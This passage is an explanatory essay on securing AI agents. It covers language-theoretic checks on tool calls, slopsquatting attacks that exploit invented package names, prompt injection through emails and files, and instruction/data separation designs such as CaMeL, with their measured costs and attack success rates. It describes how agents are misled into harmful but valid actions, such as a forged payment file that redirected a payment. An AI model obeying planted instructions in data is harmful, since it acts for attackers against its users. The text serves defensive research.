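run p
delete the bookings table
```

For any program p, it is possible to write a second program that deletes a table if and only if p finishes. A checker that could always tell whether a program deletes data could therefore tell whether any p finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

The theorem still allows three defenses. A checker can reject every program it can't verify, including some harmless ones. The developer can restrict the language until the question becomes decidable. Or the system can block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it, which requires no prediction.

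Limiting a program's running time makes some questions about it decidable, because a checker can run the program on a given input and see what happens, but it doesn't limit how complicated the program's meaning can be. Momot and colleagues point to Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose transactions can run programs and which limits their running time by charging a fee for every operation. In 2016 somebody took a large sum from an Ethereum investment fund called The DAO by using its program in a way that its programmers hadn't foreseen.

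### A database tool that never deletes data

One of the policies that von Hippel and Miyazono want a safety system to enforce is that a database tool never deletes data. Whether a program can check this in advance depends on what the tool accepts:

| What the model supplies | How to check that it deletes nothing |
|---|---|
| The name of a stored query, with values | Review each stored query once |
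| A filter, such as a city and a price | Review the code that writes the query |
| One SQL statement | Parse it and accept only a read-only sublanguage |
| A Python program with a database connection | No method works for every program |

The third row needs care because a PostgreSQL query that looks read-only can call a stored function that deletes records. The sublanguage must therefore include only functions that someone has reviewed. Otherwise, checking one statement again means checking an arbitrary program.

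The policy also needs a better definition. A statement that replaces every guest's email address with an empty string deletes no rows, but the addresses are gone. "Never changes anything" is a safer rule and easier to check.

Even in the last row, the developer can enforce the policy with a read-only database account or a sandbox, without analysing the program. It is hopeless to give the program full access and try to decide from its text whether it will misuse that access. If the tool's functions include deleting old bookings, the developer can't tell from any of these checks whether the model chose the right bookings.

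### Package names that don't exist

Programmers install packages by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes invent package names. The invented name fits the registry's grammar, and the install command is syntactically correct. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can collect names that models tend to invent and publish malware under them, a technique known as slopsquatting.

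Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put roughly 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from late 2025 and early 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so the worst models have improved far more than the best. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' products. Churilov tested the models without search tools, and an agent that looks names up may do better.

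Attackers have registered few of these names so far. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months. At least one of the new packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of them. Some owners may be researchers reserving names to protect others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists rejects a name only while it is unregistered, when it is harmless because installing it fails. Once an attacker registers the name, the package passes the check. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. They added a classifier that assesses packages by name and registry details, but it gives an estimate rather than a decision.

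*PackMonitor* (2026) tries to prevent invented package names by monitoring the model during decoding. The protection depends on which list of packages the monitor uses. A list of everything in the public registry includes the attacker's package too. A list of packages and versions that the organisation has approved gives much stronger protection, though somebody has to review each addition.

Comparing the command with the user's request may not help either, because the mistake can come from the user. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a prompt asked for help with a package that doesn't exist, and 16 of 17 models wrote instructions for it. The command matched the request exactly, but the user wanted working software rather than a package with that particular name.

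### When an attacker gets a valid request

The most serious objection to applying LangSec here is that an attacker who can mislead a model can make it output a well-formed request for something the tool is designed to do, such as paying an invoice or forwarding a document. This attack doesn't need malformed JSON or a parser flaw, and no grammar will detect it, because the same string can be a legitimate request in other circumstances.

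The objection is right about detection. The reply is that recognition can limit what a misled model is able to ask for. Let A be the set of actions that pass both the grammar and the policy, and let h(a) be the harm that action a would do if an attacker chose it. The worst that one call can do is

H(A) = max h(a), over all a in A

Removing actions from A can lower H(A) but never raise it. If the refund tool accepts any order number and any amount below $500, a misled model can send $499 to a stranger. If the tool accepts only orders that the logged-in customer has returned, and the application looks up the price, the worst outcome is a refund for the wrong return.

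But H(A) depends on the most harmful action left in the set, not on how many actions there are. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of output by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted text to one bit, and the system in the paper can allow such an answer to affect an important action. One bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions, but if the answer decides whether a loan is approved, an attacker who controls it can still get the loan approved.

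The reply therefore works well when the developer can remove a tool's dangerous options, but not when the dangerous action is the tool's purpose. For example, an assistant that pays new suppliers has to be able to send money to accounts it has not paid before. The application needs a separate source of authority for such a tool, such as a person's approval.

### Why prompts have no such grammar

It would be better to stop the model from following instructions planted in data, but developers can't separate the two as reliably as parameterised queries do for SQL. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. A database engine treats instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark the untrusted part of a prompt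 and train the model not to follow instructions there, but training doesn't guarantee that it won't.

A better grammar for English wouldn't solve this either. A recogniser works from the string alone, but the same sentence can be an instruction in one place and data in another. "Please send the signed contract to Maria" is an instruction if the user types it, but data if it appears in an email the user wants summarised. If the user says "do what my manager asks in this email", it becomes an instruction again. Its status depends on who wrote it and what authority the user has given that person, and neither is a property of the string.

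A filter for suspicious phrases is also weak because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. David C therefore regards the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to constrain its actions with ordinary, deterministic code. He suggests gauging the risk by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the model's tools.

Researchers do not yet know whether future models could have a firm boundary. The call for the 2026 NeurIPS workshop *Foundations of Language Model Security* asks whether the weakness is inherent in current architectures, and notes that researchers still lack a shared formal definition of security for language models.

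### Separating instructions from data by design

Since 2025, researchers have built the separation into the software around the model. The best-known design is CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, which develops an earlier proposal by Willison to use two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a program to carry it out. For "email today's bookings to my manager", the program might be

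```
bookings = calendar.read(today)
summary = reader("Summarise these bookings", bookings)
email.send(manager, summary)
```

A quarantined model reads the bookings but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and can check a policy before every tool call. A hostile sentence in a booking can still change the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program was written before any model read the booking.

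Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such patterns. All follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Steer the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what the calls contain |
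| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value | Get its own document misjudged |
| Dual model | The acting model handles untrusted text only by reference | Change the text behind the reference |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes the reply | Influence the step before the removal |

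Some of these designs apply the LangSec rule to a model's input by putting a very small formal language between the two models. In *L3M* (2026), an agent that sorts bug reports never reads them. A quarantined model answers a question about each report, and a parser turns the answer into "yes", "no" or "unclear", treating anything unexpected as "unclear". *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) similarly requires answers about hidden parts of a web page to parse as a declared type, such as a date or a number.

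*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a shopping agent. The quarantined model reduces each product review to two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent sees only the medians, so one fake review among many has little effect. Many fake reviews can still mislead the agent, and the paper excludes false information from its security claim.

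They also argue that an integer can't contain an instruction, but that is a safe assumption only if the integer's range is limited. A number from 0 to 10 carries about 3.5 bits, while an integer of unlimited length can encode any text, and a capable model might decode it.

### What the separation costs

An agent that has to plan before it sees any data will fail at some tasks. Researchers have measured the loss in several ways:

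| Design and test | Effect on completed tasks |
|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks, on industrial maintenance tasks | 21.6 points fewer on average, 13.4 for the two strongest models |
| CaMeL with policy checks, on banking tasks | 18 of 48, about half the number without the checks |
| Costa and colleagues' FIDES without policy checks, on office tasks | 6.3% fewer than an ordinary agent |

The first result comes from Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and the second from Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*. The tests differ too much to rank the designs, but they suggest that strict policies reduce the number of tasks completed at least as much as the separation does. Many ordinary tasks require an action based on untrusted text, which a strict policy forbids. FIDES loses fewer tasks because it hides a tool's result from the planning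 model only when the result would restrict later actions. Under the same policies, it completed 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

The separation also uses more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that CaMeL increased the models' output from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 on one set of computer-use tasks. The separation is poorly suited to long projects too. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a software engineer has to revise the plan after each test result, which a plan fixed in advance doesn't allow.

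In return, the average attack success rate in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They traced the remaining successes to agents that passed retrieved text to one another as instructions, and a separate channel for such text reduced the rate to zero. One of the five models, GPT-5.5, had resisted every attack without these defenses. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might have succeeded, so the benchmark can't show how much the guarantee helps the newest models.

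The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) objects that even CaMeL's restricted version of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small language for agents and proved in Lean that untrusted data can't influence protected actions unless the program explicitly approves it. Their agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

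Both successful attacks involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent made the attacker's payment by following the user's instruction. Forbidding payments based on files would have stopped the attacks, but it would also have prevented the user's task. CaMeL's developers had met the same case and placed it outside their threat model. To tell the forged request from a genuine one, the application needs information from outside the file, such as the accounts department's list of payees.
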